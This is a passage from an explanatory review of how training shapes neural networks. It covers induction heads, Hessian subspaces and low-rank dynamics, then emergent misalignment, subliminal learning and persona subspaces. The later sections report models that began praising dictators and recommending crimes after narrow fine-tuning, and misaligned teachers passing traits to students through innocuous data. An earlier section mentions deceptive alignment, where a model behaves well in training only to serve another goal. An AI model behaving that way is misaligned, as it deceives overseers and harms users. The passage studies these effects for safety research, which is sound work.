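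Developers can shift some of these stages by changing the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the same small transformer as Hoogland and colleagues. They estimated how giving each training token more weight would affect the loss geometry of each attention head, then retrained the model with different weights on the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit. Ignoring those tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Counting them four times made the heads form sooner, and models often ended with three instead of the usual one or two. The method relies on measurements of an already trained model, so it predicts the effect of changing a training run, not the outcome of a first run.

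### Does the order of learning matter?

In the model by Nam and colleagues, every skill eventually reaches full strength, so the order of learning doesn't matter if training lasts long enough. In other cases, what a network learns early might determine what it can learn later.

This sensitivity to the details of a run is called path dependence. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger discussed models that behave well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. He thought too little was known about how training selects among solutions, so he analysed high and low path dependence separately.

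If path dependence is high, circuits that form early persist and shape those that form later. A forecaster needs to know the order of learning, and an early intervention could have a large effect. If path dependence is low, training produces much the same model whatever the order, and a forecaster can ask which solution is simplest without tracking how training gets there. Late changes may also replace early circuits, so a good result halfway through training would be less reassuring.

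Consistency between runs is separate from consistency over time. Ten runs could all change in the same way late in training, and the final model would then be easy to predict from another run but hard to predict from its own midpoint.

### Evidence from repeated runs

Pretraining a language model many times is expensive, but *PolyPythias* (2025) provides fifty runs of small Pythia models. Across tasks and seeds, the models began to give non-random answers around step 1,000. Later studies used some of these runs to look for finer differences.

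Even temporary mistakes can recur across training runs. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), models given prompts that repeat a name temporarily scored well below chance during training. This happened in all nine runs, whether the researchers changed the seed, the order of the data or the initial weights. Average accuracy at the low point was 27.7%, but individual runs ranged at least from 14.7% to 36.3%. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the kinds of text that mattered most changed at similar stages in different runs, especially when only the initial weights differed. The pattern depended on model size. Scientific and technical text became more common among the least useful examples as the 160-million-weight models trained, but less common in the 410-million-weight models.

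The order in which models learn tasks also varies less between seeds than the timing does. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trained six sizes of model with three seeds each. All of them learned easy tasks before hard ones, but the point at which they learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), the average gap between the best and worst of three seeds on grammar tests was 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1. That scale compresses differences near and below chance, so the seeds look somewhat more alike than they would in raw accuracy.

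All these studies measure what models do on tasks where the training data largely determine the right behavior. Dispositions may be different, because the data can leave open how a model should behave in new situations. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) stresses that two models can reach the same training loss in different ways and behave differently after deployment.

Wang and Murfet tested such a case by training networks to decide whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks, using ten seeds and ten orderings of the data. Although the networks learned from the same examples, most learned to count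 and some learned to check the nesting. Their average accuracy on the omitted strings was 31%.

According to the theory behind the LLC, when two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower coefficient is more probable. With n examples and a difference of d between the coefficients, the odds in its favour are roughly n^d, so a difference of 0.5 and 10,000 examples would give odds of 100 to 1. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Wang and Murfet treat the idea that SGD behaves similarly as a hypothesis. The theory also can't predict which rule a particular seed will produce.

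They could still change the odds by finding training examples that affected the two solutions' coefficients differently and adding more of them. Both rules give the same answer on the added strings, so the new examples did not directly teach either rule. When the researchers added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, nearly all the variation between runs disappeared. All 100 new networks counted, with an average accuracy of 0.4% on the omitted strings.

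Another set of strings, with nearly equal numbers of each bracket, raised average accuracy to 50%. Wang and Murfet had correctly predicted which way the networks would shift, but they expected the shift to happen because these strings would raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, the LLC fell for both solutions, and it fell further for nesting.

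## The small subspaces found in image classifiers

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, by Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, appeared to show that training moves an image classifier's weights in only ten directions, but later experiments, which reproduced its measurements, showed that most of the learning happens outside them. If training had been confined to those ten directions, a forecaster could have studied them and ignored the millions of others.

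### The Hessian and its steepest directions

The Hessian is a square matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope of the loss with respect to weight i changes as weight j increases. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that eigenvector.

For example, suppose the two-weight network a·w·x has reached its target of 2 with w = a = √2. Both rows of the Hessian are then (2, 2). The eigenvalue along (1, 1) is 4, because raising both weights changes their product. The eigenvalue along (1, −1) is 0, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount hardly changes the product. The matrix H in the earlier linear model with three examples was also a Hessian, but it stayed fixed, while the Hessian of a deeper network changes as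 the weights move.

In a classifier with k classes, about k eigenvalues of the Hessian are usually much larger than the rest. Their eigenvectors span the top, or dominant, subspace. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in this subspace while training a fully connected network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In all three networks, the share started small and quickly rose to nearly 1, so almost all of the gradient lay in ten directions.

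Finding the top eigenvectors takes a lot of computation, so for a wider range of networks they used a measure that is faster to compute, the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and the product Hg. A random vector in the whole weight space would score close to 0, and they estimated that a random vector in the top subspace would score about 0.87. The measured averages ranged from 0.86, for networks trained on random labels, to 0.99, for a network fitting a noisy sine wave. A convolutional network trained with Adam scored 0.89.

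Gur-Ari and colleagues also measured how much of the later top eigenvectors lay within the earlier top subspace, to test whether the subspace lasts. After about 100 steps, the overlap remained substantial for the rest of the measured period, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within the subspace. The next ten eigenvectors were not stable in this way. When the researchers varied the size of the subspace, the overlap was steady up to nine dimensions and then declined, so the number of classes seems to set the size.

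They argued from these results that learning may happen in the top subspace. A small gradient descent step lowers the loss by about η times the gradient's squared length. If the top subspace holds 95% of that squared length, a step confined to it should achieve about 95% of the decrease.

They supported this with a solvable model, a two-class linear classifier in which all examples of a class are identical. Its gradient always lies in the top subspace. But the loss is flat in every other direction, so the model can't show what happens when the loss slopes gently downwards in some of those directions.

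### Removing most of the gradient

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024; ICLR 2025) tested the argument directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained each network with ordinary SGD until the dominant subspace held about 95% of the gradient's length (90% of its squared length). They then continued training in three ways: with ordinary SGD, with each update projected onto the dominant subspace, and with the dominant part of each update removed. They recomputed the subspace at every step.

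| Network | Training data | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three layers, tanh | 5,000 MNIST digits | 0.01 |
| Convolutional, three layers, ReLU | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.001 |
| Transformer, two layers | 1,000 film-review sentences, labelled positive or negative | 0.001 |

All three networks used squared-error loss and batches of 50. When Song and colleagues kept only the part of each update inside the dominant subspace, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. When they removed that part instead, the loss fell about as fast as with ordinary SGD, even though they had discarded most of each update.

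At the time of the switch, the convolutional network had reached only 53% training accuracy and the transformer 69%, so both still had plenty of room to improve. Training inside the dominant subspace also failed with cross-entropy loss and with two standard image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-8. In a preliminary test on the full MNIST dataset, removing the dominant part did not harm accuracy on new images either.

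These experiments don't cover the first steps of training, before the gradient has concentrated. The networks and datasets were also small.

### How a large gradient can achieve little

Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss that has two weights and is shaped like a steep, narrow valley:

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the slopes are 10 and 0.5, so the x direction holds 99.75% of the gradient's squared length. But x contributes only 0.05 of the 0.175 loss, and y contributes the other 0.125.

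With a learning rate of 0.0001, each step of full-batch gradient descent shrinks x by 10% and y by 0.01%, so x soon gets close to zero and the gradient then points almost entirely along y. SGD can't keep x at zero because each random batch adds either 100xy or −100xy to the loss, which at y = 0.5 pushes x by 0.005 in a random direction. These pushes balance the pull back towards zero when x is typically about 0.011 away from it.

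At that point, the downhill part of each step lowers the loss by 0.0125 on average, and the random push raises it by the same amount. The argument that learning happens in the top subspace is based only on the decrease. Movement along y lowers the loss by only 0.000025 per step, but the noise hardly affects it, and y halves in about 6,900 steps. If updates could change only x, y would stay at 0.5 and the loss could never fall below 0.125.

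If this explanation is right, the concentration of the gradient should depend on noise. Song and colleagues switched the MNIST network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent after 20,000 steps, and the share of the gradient in the dominant subspace dropped almost to zero. When they switched another run from full batches to SGD, the share jumped to nearly 1. Smaller batches also concentrated the gradient more. Yet SGD and full-batch gradient descent followed nearly the same path through weight space.

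High learning rates concentrate the gradient in the dominant subspace even without random batches. With full batches and a learning rate of 0.1, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue rises to about 20, the stability limit (2/0.1), and the weights then bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss. The gradient points mostly across the valley, but the network again can't learn if its updates are confined to the dominant subspace.

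Song and colleagues present the valley as a plausible explanation and have no general theory of it. Under SGD, the gradient of a classifier does concentrate in about one direction per class, as originally measured, but this concentration reflects noise and curvature more than what the network is learning.

### Gradient, movement and learning

The direction of the gradient, the direction the weights move and the direction in which learning happens need not be the same. In the valley example, the gradient points along x, but over a long run the weights move along y, and the learning happens along y too. Principal component analysis of the path would therefore pick out y, even though the Hessian's top eigenvector is x.

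This is why a different kind of small subspace can work. Song and colleagues cite an experiment by Tao Li and others, who sampled the weights of ResNet-8 during training on CIFAR-10 and found the 15 directions that best described the path. Training confined to those directions reached the same test accuracy as ordinary training. This result shows that the directions were useful, which the path's concentration in a few components would not show by itself, since a random walk's path is concentrated in the same way. However, finding the directions required an initial phase of ordinary training, so they couldn't have been used for a forecast made before the run.

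With Adam, the movement of the weights differs even more from the gradient. On the MNIST task, between 5% and 50% of the length of each Adam update lay in the dominant subspace, and this share tended to fall during training. For the transformer, Song and colleagues measured the effective learning rate of full-batch Adam, which is how far it moved the weights relative to the gradient. Over the first 1,000 steps, this rate averaged 0.0004 in the dominant directions and 2.66 in the others, while plain gradient descent used 0.01 in both. Adam therefore suppressed movement in the directions where the gradient was large but unhelpful, which may partly explain why it trains networks faster.

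It is also hard to establish that a subspace persists. Some optimisers save memory by keeping only the part of each gradient that lies in a small subspace, assuming that the subspace drifts slowly. *No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) found that only a small core of such a subspace is reproducible. Outside that core, estimates from two different batches disagreed as much as estimates made many steps apart, so most of the apparent rotation was estimation noise. Gur-Ari and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the Hessian on all the training data, which is impractical for a large language model.

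### Directions that training leaves unchanged

We can also study which differences in the initial weights survive training, rather than where the weights move. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Nora Belrose and Adam Scherlis treated a training run as a function that turns initial weights into final weights. The Jacobian of this function is a matrix that shows how much each final weight would change if a given initial weight had been slightly different.

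Suppose we train the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ only on examples in which x₂ is 0. Training determines w₁ regardless of its initial value, so the corresponding singular value is 0. The slope for w₂ is always zero, so any change to its initial value carries over unchanged to its final value, and the corresponding singular value is 1. The initial value of w₂ has no effect on the output when x₂ is 0, as in the training examples, but it fully determines the output for the unfamiliar input (0, 1).

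Belrose and Scherlis found something similar in a network with one hidden layer and 4,810 weights, trained on small images of handwritten digits. About 3,000 of the Jacobian's singular values were extremely close to 1, and training left initial differences along the corresponding directions almost unaltered. They call the span of these directions the bulk. Training amplified initial differences along about 500 other directions and shrank them along about 750.

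(Song and colleagues use "bulk" for everything outside the dominant subspace, which includes directions that training changes a lot. So there's no contradiction when Song and colleagues find that networks learn in their bulk, and Belrose and Scherlis find that networks can hardly learn in theirs.)

Changing the trained weights along bulk directions had almost no effect on the network's outputs for test images. For images of random noise, the same changes affected outputs about as much as changes along other directions did. Changes along bulk directions also affected outputs much more for digits with inverted colours than for ordinary digits.

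The location of the bulk depends mainly on the images. Two networks with different random starts had much more similar bulks than chance would produce, and so did two networks trained on the same images, one with correct labels and one with shuffled labels. A network trained on random noise had hardly any bulk. In an untrained network, Belrose and Scherlis found about 600 directions in which small changes to the weights barely affected its outputs on digits. These directions overlapped strongly with the bulk. A forecaster could therefore use unlabelled data to estimate, before training, many of the directions in which the weights will not change.

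A network's random initial weights, rather than its training data, can therefore determine part of its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Two networks could agree on every familiar input and still disagree on unfamiliar ones, as in Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment. Because we know the initial weights, we can roughly predict the bulk part of the final weights, but we can't deduce the outputs from that part alone because they also depend on the directions that training changes.

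Random noise and inverted digits are extreme cases. Belrose and Scherlis did not test milder changes, such as a new style of handwriting, so we don't know how much the bulk matters for the unfamiliar inputs a deployed model normally receives. Most of the singular values were also close to 1 in a larger network with 61,706 weights, but computing them took hundreds of processor-days. Belrose and Scherlis did not compute the directions for that network, so they could not check whether its bulk affects only unfamiliar inputs. For a network with a billion weights, the full Jacobian would have a billion billion entries.

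### A subspace known before training

The best-supported small subspace in nonlinear networks comes from extending an exact result for linear ones. Yaras and colleagues had proved that each weight matrix in a deep linear network learns within a small block, whose size depends on the target. Alec Xu, Can Yaras and colleagues show in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* that a similar result holds approximately for fully connected networks with smooth activation functions. We can compute the subspace's directions before training, from the initial weights and the first gradient.

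The theorem covers the first layer of a two-layer network with d inputs and K outputs. It assumes that:

- the inputs are whitened, and K is less than half of d;
- the activation function is zero at zero, with bounded first and second derivatives;
- the first layer is at least as wide as the input and starts as a small number ε times a matrix with orthonormal columns;
- the second layer stays fixed;
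- training uses full-batch gradient descent on squared error with a small enough learning rate, and the errors stay bounded.

In suitable fixed coordinates, the first layer's weight matrix splits into four blocks. If the layer is exactly as wide as the input, the main block has 2K rows and 2K columns. Let p = d − 2K. The theorem limits how far each of the other three blocks can move in one step:

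movement / √p ≤ C × η × √(s²A²/p + q²)

Here s is the largest singular value of the current gradient, q is the (K + 1)th largest, and C is a constant. A measures how far the gradient's K strongest directions have turned since the start. It ranges from 0, if they have not turned, to √K, if they have turned completely. If the gradient has only K directions and they never turn, both q and A are zero, and all movement stays in the main block.

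The division by √p makes the bound look tighter than it is. If d = 784 and K = 10, then p = 764, and with s = 1, q = 0.01 and A = 0.5 the right-hand side is about 0.02 × Cη. Multiplying by √p gives the block's total movement, which could be as large as 0.57 × Cη. This is not small compared with a gradient whose largest singular value is 1. The theorem also limits only single steps, and small movements could add up. Alec Xu and colleagues derive a bound that shrinks late in training, but they assume that the gradient decays steadily and keeps its K dominant directions. Small networks behaved this way in their tests.

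The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the bound. In networks that met the theorem's conditions, with 64 inputs and four outputs, the main block accounted for almost all the change in the first layer. Training the second layer as well made little difference. In four-layer networks, similar blocks accounted for almost all the change with full-batch gradient descent. They accounted for most of it with Adam and Muon, though less than with SGD.

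Smoothness matters because a smooth activation function is nearly a straight line close to zero. When the initial weights are tiny, the first gradient is almost the same as in a linear network, so it has only about K strong directions. ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1 however small its input is. Different neurons therefore respond to different examples from the start, so the first gradient has many strong directions and a single step can move the network well outside the block.

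Alec Xu and colleagues then built small networks that start in the predicted subspace. They compared an ordinary four-layer network of width 784 with a compressed one of width 20 on Fashion MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing in ten classes. The compressed network has about 40,000 weights instead of about 1.9 million. The two networks had almost the same test loss and accuracy throughout training. Compressed networks that started in a random subspace of the same size ended with a noticeably higher loss.

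Training could rotate the subspace these networks started in, because it could change the two outer matrices that connect each network's narrow layers to the full-sized input and output. Networks whose starting subspace was off by up to 45 degrees did nearly as well, those off by 60 and 75 degrees did worse, and those off by 90 degrees never did better than guessing.

The CIFAR-10 experiment compressed only the last three layers of VGG-16. The convolutional layers came from a network already trained on ImageNet. When all the layers were trained, the compressed network was very close in accuracy to the ordinary one, although it took more epochs (passes through the data). When only the last three layers were trained, it fell 5–10 percentage points short. Wider compressed layers narrowed the gap to 2–3 points. Versions that started in a random subspace never did better than guessing, whether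 all the layers were trained or only the last three.

This predicts where the weights will move, and it takes one forward and one backward pass. It is much less informative about behaviour, because the size of the subspace depends on the number of outputs and not on what the network learns about them. It also may not carry over to language models. Alec Xu and colleagues did not test attention layers, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible output tokens, usually far more than the number of dimensions in its internal state. K would then not be less than half of d, as the result requires, and a block of size 2K would be larger than the weight matrix.

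## Narrow fine-tuning that causes broad misalignment

Even when we know where the weights will move, a model's behaviour can be hard to foresee. For example, in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

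The researchers also fine-tuned models on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course. These models showed little of the broad misalignment, so the code alone can't explain it. The models trained without that context gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, but Nadaf cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein in which the effect largely failed to reproduce across open-weight models. Most of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices.

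### A forecast from two gradients

Let B be any smooth measure of a model's behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer to some question. Let L be the loss on the fine-tuning data. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of L. For a small step, B therefore changes by about

−η × (∇B · ∇L)

This is the calculation behind the neural tangent kernel, with a measure of behaviour in place of one of the outputs. If the weight changes that lower the loss also tend to raise B, fine-tuning will raise B even if none of the data is about B. We can compute both gradients from the existing model without training it. The forecast holds beyond the first step only if the gradients don't change much, as in the lazy regime.

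The change in B also depends on the optimiser. Suppose a model has two weights, ∇L is (−2, 0.1) and ∇B is (1, 3). With η = 0.01, one step of gradient descent raises B by 0.017. Adam's first step moves each weight by 0.01 in the direction opposite to its gradient, so the step is (0.01, −0.01) and B falls by 0.02. A forecast based on the wrong optimiser can therefore get the direction of the change wrong.

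### Subliminal learning

The same formula explains how one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. In one of their examples, which Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) retell in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, a "teacher" model that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. Students can also pick up misalignment from a teacher's numbers or code.

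Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the student's first step can't move it away from the teacher's trait. Suppose both models start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small step that lowers some loss T, which changes its weights by Δ. Let J be the matrix of output gradients on the inputs where the student will imitate the teacher. The teacher's outputs on those inputs change by about JΔ. If the student minimises half the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ, and the inner product of this step with the teacher's is

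Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²

This can't be negative. Since Δ points against the gradient of T, the student's step also lowers T, unless the teacher's outputs on those inputs didn't change. The result holds for any inputs, including ones unrelated to T.

The proof requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights so that they have the same J, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out. If their starting weights differ, the student's step uses a different matrix, and the inner product can be negative.

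For example, take a network with outputs a·w·x and b·w·x, in which all three weights start at 1 and the input is 1. Training a teacher to bring the first output to 2, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves a and w to 1.1 in one step, which also raises the second output to 1.1. A student with the same starting weights that imitates only the teacher's second output moves w and b to 1.01, so its first output rises from 1 to 1.01. Another student starts with a = 1 and w = b = −1, so its second output is also 1. Imitating the teacher's second output moves this student's w to −1.01, so its first output falls from −1 to −1.01, further from the teacher's target of 2.

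The theorem covers only the student's first update, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) emphasises. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect lasts beyond that update. Their teacher learned to classify handwritten digits with ten of its 13 outputs. The student imitated only the other three, and only on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the student averaged 55.3% accuracy on real digits, compared with about 10% by chance, although it had never trained on a digit or on any of the ten digit outputs.

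The gradients for imitating the teacher and for classifying digits had a positive inner product on 78% of steps. Their average cosine was only 0.0075, so a tiny overlap was enough when it persisted. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of the imitation gradient at each step, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student imitated the teacher just as well. Reducing the overlap early in training left accuracy at 49.0%.

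Subliminal learning in language models matches the theorem less closely. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Traits passed to the student with LoRA but not when training changed all the weights, and with Adam but not with plain SGD, even when SGD reached a similarly low loss. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent and doesn't require low-rank updates, so something else must determine when the effect is large enough to notice.

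Even so, a developer can't judge a distilled model's safety from its training text alone. Askin and colleagues had student models write their own responses to harmless prompts, and a misaligned teacher model only scored the words. The students became misaligned, more strongly than when they trained on text the teacher wrote.

### Finding a persona subspace before fine-tuning

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that language models already represent what kind of author is writing, because pretraining text comes from many kinds of people. Training on harmful advice might shift this representation towards a reckless or malicious author, which would affect answers on every topic. Nadaf calls this the inference account. The alternative is the accumulation account, in which the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour.

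To test these accounts, Nadaf looked for a representation of the author in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model passes information between layers through its residual stream, a list of 5,120 numbers per token that each layer reads and adds to.

Nadaf first had the model write a response under neutral instructions. The model then processed that response twice, once after instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after instructions describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Any difference in the residual stream therefore reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf averaged this difference over the response and repeated the procedure for other descriptions. For each topic, the four strongest singular directions of these averaged differences span the persona subspace.

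The persona subspaces for four topics, including code and sports, overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 0.0008 (4/5,120). Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across topics (0.801), so the overlap alone doesn't show that Nadaf found anything specific to character. But about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

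These are subspaces of the model's internal activity, not of its weights. Nothing in the construction implies that training preserves them.

### What the first step predicts

For questions unrelated to the training data, Nadaf measured behaviour with a margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer to the same question. For each group of similar questions, the forecast was the inner product of the margin's gradient with the direction of Adam's first step. A positive value means the first step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely.

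Insecure code had a higher value than the same code with the educational framing in 69% of 75 groups. The difference was only about 7% of what the two datasets had in common. Nadaf then fine-tuned on each dataset and measured the margin at six checkpoints. Across groups, the forecasts correlated with the actual changes at 0.77 to 0.80, even after 375 steps. The relation was nearly the same at steps 20 and 375, so the part of the change the forecast captured had already appeared by step 20.

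The first-step values do predict the effects of fine-tuning, but mainly by showing which questions have margins that shift easily. The margin rose on average under both fine-tunes, and the first-step values for insecure and educational code correlated at 0.99 across groups. A developer could therefore have predicted the effects of the insecure-code fine-tune almost as well from the educational-code values.

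Comparing datasets by their first steps would also have given false alarms. The average cosine with the margin's gradient was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for harmless chat, and 0.0316 for insecure code that Nadaf had scrambled to destroy the link between prompts and answers. For a random direction, it was about 0.000003, so ordinary text of any kind pushes towards the misaligned answers much more than a random direction does.

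The models' answers did not separate the datasets as expected either. A second language model judged 400 answers from each fine-tuned model and counted an answer as misaligned if it was harmful but coherent. It counted 1.8–5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on educational code. If anything, this reverses the order Betley and colleagues found. Nadaf's evidence that the framing matters therefore comes from gradients, and these experiments don't show that the difference affected what the models wrote.

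The first step also predicts the finished weights poorly. In three published models that were broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice, the total weight change pointed towards the misaligned answers only a fifth to a seventh as strongly as a first step on insecure code did. Nobody has measured the weight changes between the first step and the end of training.

### Removing the subspace from activations or from weights

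Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing the persona subspace from the residual stream each time the model processed text. In a separate experiment, Nadaf instead removed the same subspace from the weight gradients, so the weights that write to the residual stream could not change in those directions.

| Change during fine-tuning | Broadly misaligned answers | Score for the trained bad behaviour |
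|---|---|---|
| None (activation experiment) | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | – |
| None (weight experiment) | 26.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace removed from weight gradients | 26.6% | 0.819 |
| Only the persona part of weight gradients kept | 11.5% | 0.507 |

Removing the subspace from the activations prevented broad misalignment on all 83 groups of test questions, while removing it from the weight gradients had almost no effect. The comparison is imperfect because the activation experiment trained seven kinds of weight matrix and the weight-gradient experiment trained only two, so Nadaf compared each result with its own control.

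Conversely, when Nadaf added the subspace to the original model's activations at five increasing strengths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4%, and nearly all the responses stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same size produced no misalignment.

Filtering weight gradients can fail to stop a layer's output from moving in the persona directions. Each layer adds a vector Wz to the residual stream, where W is a weight matrix and z is the activity inside the layer. The filter stops W from changing in the persona directions, but W already has some weights in those directions, so Wz can still move along them if earlier layers change z. Similarly, in the two-weight network a·w·x with x = 1, freezing a at 0.5 doesn't stop the output from reaching 2, because w can grow to 4. Removing the persona subspace from the activations at the chosen layers prevents this movement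 there, no matter which weights produced it.

The same problem affects any method that tries to control a disposition through a subspace of weights. Even if we know which activations express the disposition, we don't know which weight changes will produce them, so the disposition can form even when training satisfies a constraint on the weights exactly. Proving that training stays in some region of weight space would not predict a disposition unless we also knew what activations the weights in that region could produce.

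Editing the weights after training didn't work either. The persona subspace accounted for only 0.3% of the total weight change in the published misaligned models, and deleting that part did not reduce broad misalignment. Nadaf also removed the subspace from the weights that write to the residual stream. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again, about 97% of them lay in the subspace the edit was supposed to clear.

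These results rule out only one choice of weight directions. Kitkana and Arora stopped a trait by filtering weight gradients, but they removed the gradient of the trait and recalculated it at each step. Nadaf did not try the equivalent for misalignment. A developer who did would need a good measure of the unwanted behaviour beforehand, which is hard to get when they don't expect the behaviour.

Nadaf tried a weight subspace built from the weight changes of the three published misaligned models. Forbidding changes in this subspace lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. But the evidence was borderline (p = 0.052 when Nadaf counted groups of questions), and building the subspace required models that were already misaligned. The loss was about seven times as curved in this subspace as in a random one, and the subspace had no flat directions. Flat directions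 in the loss therefore don't seem to explain why misalignment spreads.

The success with activations has serious limits too. The fine-tuned model lost its trained behaviour entirely, as the table shows. This may be because giving reckless advice on one topic is part of the same disposition as the broad misalignment, or because the intervention removed the model's ability to represent any character. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these explanations. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%, so a misaligned model probably has other ways to express misalignment. All of these results come from one model of one size, trained with LoRA.

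### Is there a single direction for misalignment?

If different harmful datasets pushed models in the same direction, developers could look for that direction whatever the data were about. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. The resulting directions were similar for models trained on different datasets, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Nadaf found that the activations of the three published models had also shifted in nearly the same direction (0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters).

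Those three models all learned from harmful advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of data and found much less agreement. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04.

Removing the wrong direction could also make a model worse. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. The comparison has no random-direction control, so we can't tell how much of the rise is specific to the insecure-code direction. Still, the rise is a clear reason not to use a direction from one dataset to repair a model trained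 on another.

The format of the data explains some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. They also rewrote a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences as code. In a Qwen model, the directions from the two formats of medical advice had a cosine of only 0.46. Using code format reduced misalignment by about half on average. Askin and colleagues used 12 datasets that combined three topics with four tasks, such as giving advice or summarising. They similarly found that misalignment spread more strongly to questions with the same task than to questions on the same topic.

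These findings contradict the idea of a universal misalignment direction, but they may still be compatible with Nadaf's subspace. Two perpendicular directions can lie in the same four-dimensional subspace. The two sets of results also have different sources, since Nadaf's subspaces came from descriptions of a speaker and Li and colleagues' directions came from fine-tuned models. To settle the question, someone would need to measure whether the insecure-code direction lies in the same model's persona subspace. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the competing explanations rest on different data, models and training methods, so we can't yet test them against one another.

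Li and colleagues also object to the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that resembled the training data, while models instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern. In the instructed models, the correlation between harmfulness and resemblance to the training data averaged −0.08, but it was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another. The comparison shows that instructions and fine-tuning have different effects, but it doesn't rule out a persona that fine-tuning activates more strongly in some contexts than others.

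### Forecasts from the training data

A test prompt's similarity to the fine-tuning data helps predict how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer will be. Li and colleagues averaged the original model's activations on the fine-tuning prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from this average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers, compared with −0.07 for the original models' answers.

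This could help a developer decide which questions to test first. The correlation overstates how well distance would predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. For the advice datasets, open-ended questions, which leave more room for a harmful answer, were also closer to the training data. The insecure code dataset did not have this problem. Distance did not predict the effect of small changes in wording, such as adding random tokens to a prompt. Li and colleagues could partly predict these effects with a fitted direction, but fitting it required answers from the fine-tuned model.

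In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded activations on training and test prompts before and after fine-tuning two Qwen models with 32 billion weights. Using the 128 main directions in which activations shifted on training prompts, they could largely reconstruct the shifts on test prompts, with cosines of about 0.7 to 0.9. Test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning also shifted in more similar ways. This overlap explained 84% of the variation in similarity at a middle layer, but only 26% at the last layer. Overlap with random directions explained 3% at the middle layer.

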